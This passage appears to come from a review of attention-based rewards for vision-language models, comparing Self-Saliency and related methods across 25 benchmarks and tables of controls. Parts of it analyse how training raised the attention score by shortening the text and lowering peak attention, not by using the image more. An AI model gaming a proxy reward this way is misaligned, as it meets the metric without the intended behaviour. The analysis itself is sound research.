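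A model can raise φ in more than one way. Suppose it gives the bananas an attention of 0.2, the crate 0.3 and an empty corner of the photograph 0.4 (invented numbers). The sentence "The bananas are green" then has a φ of 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. The model could raise φ to 0.75 by increasing its attention to the bananas to 0.3 or by writing about the crate instead. It could also keep the sentence and raise φ to 0.67 by reducing its attention to the corner to 0.3, without paying more attention to the bananas.

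The score doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true. A model that attends to green bananas while writing "The bananas are yellow" can score as high as one that names the right colour, provided the detector finds the bananas in both cases. Only the rewards for the answer distinguish the two models.

The empty corner in the example is realistic. Berger and colleagues examined four vision-language models and found that the patch with the most attention was always in a corner. In Qwen3-VL, it received 6.6 times the average. The boxes in the Visual CoT dataset tend to be nearer the middle. The Visual CoT paper describes them as regions that human annotators considered important, although many come from text recognition or existing object annotations.

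### Results on 25 benchmarks

Papers on this subject tend to use different benchmarks, so Berger and colleagues tested all the models on the same 25. They also retrained two earlier methods, Saliency-R1 and EASE, using boxes annotated for the question.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-VL | 61.1 |
| After fine-tuning on written reasoning | 62.7 |
| Reinforcement learning without an attention reward | 63.5 |
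| Saliency-R1 | 63.6 |
| EASE | 62.9 |
| Attention reward for a fixed rectangle in the centre | 63.4 |
| Attention reward for objects named in the question | 63.3 |
| Self-Saliency | 64.3 |

The fairest comparison is with the model that had the same training but no attention reward. Self-Saliency beat it by 0.8 points on average and did better on 16 of the 25 benchmarks. If each benchmark were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time.

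Some individual gains are too large to come from the choice of questions, such as the rise from 59.8 to 64.7 on SalBench, which tests whether models detect visually obvious features. However, the paper's error bars don't include variation between training runs. The results on hallucination are mixed. Self-Saliency had the highest score on POPE, which tests whether models can tell if objects are present, but its score of 55.7 on HallusionBench was the lowest of all the main models, compared with 63.2 for the original model.

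The centre rectangle is the closest thing to a control with irrelevant regions. The model trained with it scored slightly below the one without an attention reward, even though the models attend too much to the corners and any reward that moved attention inwards might have helped. In the 2020 experiments, by contrast, irrelevant regions raised accuracy as much as human ones.

Objects named in the question didn't help either, although they are closer to the targets of earlier grounding supervision. The gain seems to require regions taken from the model's own reasoning, and it also seems to depend on details of the formula. When the researchers divided by the average attention instead of the maximum, the score was only 63.2.

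### Changing the text more than the attention

The researchers then examined how training had increased the attention reward by comparing Self-Saliency's responses to 100 held-out questions with those of the model before reinforcement learning. The average response had shrunk from 230 to 150 tokens, and the sentences referred to larger parts of the image.

They ran both models on the same 200 responses, 100 written by each, to separate the change in attention from the change in text. They then measured how much of the attention to the image fell inside the regions the text mentioned.

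| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The two rewarded heads | 46.2% | 46.2% |
| All heads in layer 22 | 61.2% | 62.1% |

With the text held fixed, the attention share in the rewarded heads didn't change. Berger and colleagues conclude that the model mainly learned to write about regions it already attended to. The rise across the whole layer is statistically significant but less than one percentage point.

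In the two rewarded heads, attention moved away from the corners, mostly to other patches along the border and to a lesser extent towards the centre. This can raise φ by lowering the maximum, as in the example with the empty corner.

It is less clear that the attention reward caused these changes. They are measured against the model before reinforcement learning, and rewarding correct answers may also have made the responses shorter. Comparing Self-Saliency with the model trained without the attention reward would separate the effects of the two rewards.

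The change in the text also weakens the centre rectangle as a control. Its target is the same whatever the model writes, so the model can't increase its reward by describing different things. Self-Saliency may have done better because it encourages short, concrete statements about visible objects, rather than because attention to those objects helps. A reward for sentences whose objects the detector can find, with no attention term, would test this.

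Changing a model's attention can also affect its scores without making it use the image more. In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) took attention away from the instructions and other tokens that come before the image, in the last quarter of LLaVA-1.5's layers and without further training. Giving that attention to the question reduced the model's tendency to answer "yes" more than giving it to the image did.

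### Controls in the five training papers

The table summarises the controls in the main experiments of the five papers that trained models in these ways. Scores are for the regular method unless marked otherwise.

| | Same training without regions | Random or irrelevant regions in training | Region removed or replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| MULAN | 73.65%, compared with 73.98% | No | No |
| VisCoT | No | No | Random crop: 0.453, compared with 0.550 |
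| GRIT | No | No | Coordinates deleted from the text, answers not reported |
| ViGoRL | 58.7%, compared with 62.9% (SAT-2) | No | No |
| Self-Saliency | 63.5, compared with 64.3 | Fixed centre rectangle: 63.4 | No |

Three of the five papers report results for a model that had equal or nearly equal training but no region information. None of them includes a model trained on random or shuffled regions, and only the VisCoT experiment shows how replacing the chosen region affects the answers. Five papers are too few to say how common these controls are in the field.

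Yan and colleagues trained a model on random coordinates, and accuracy clearly fell only on counting. This result is relevant to ViGoRL, which also writes coordinates as it reasons. ViGoRL's 4.2-point lead over the version without coordinates could come from pointing at the right places or from a side effect of writing coordinates, such as dividing the reasoning into more steps. Shuffling the points in the 30,000 examples before training would help distinguish these explanations. The reward wouldn't need to change, because it checks only that the coordinates are valid.
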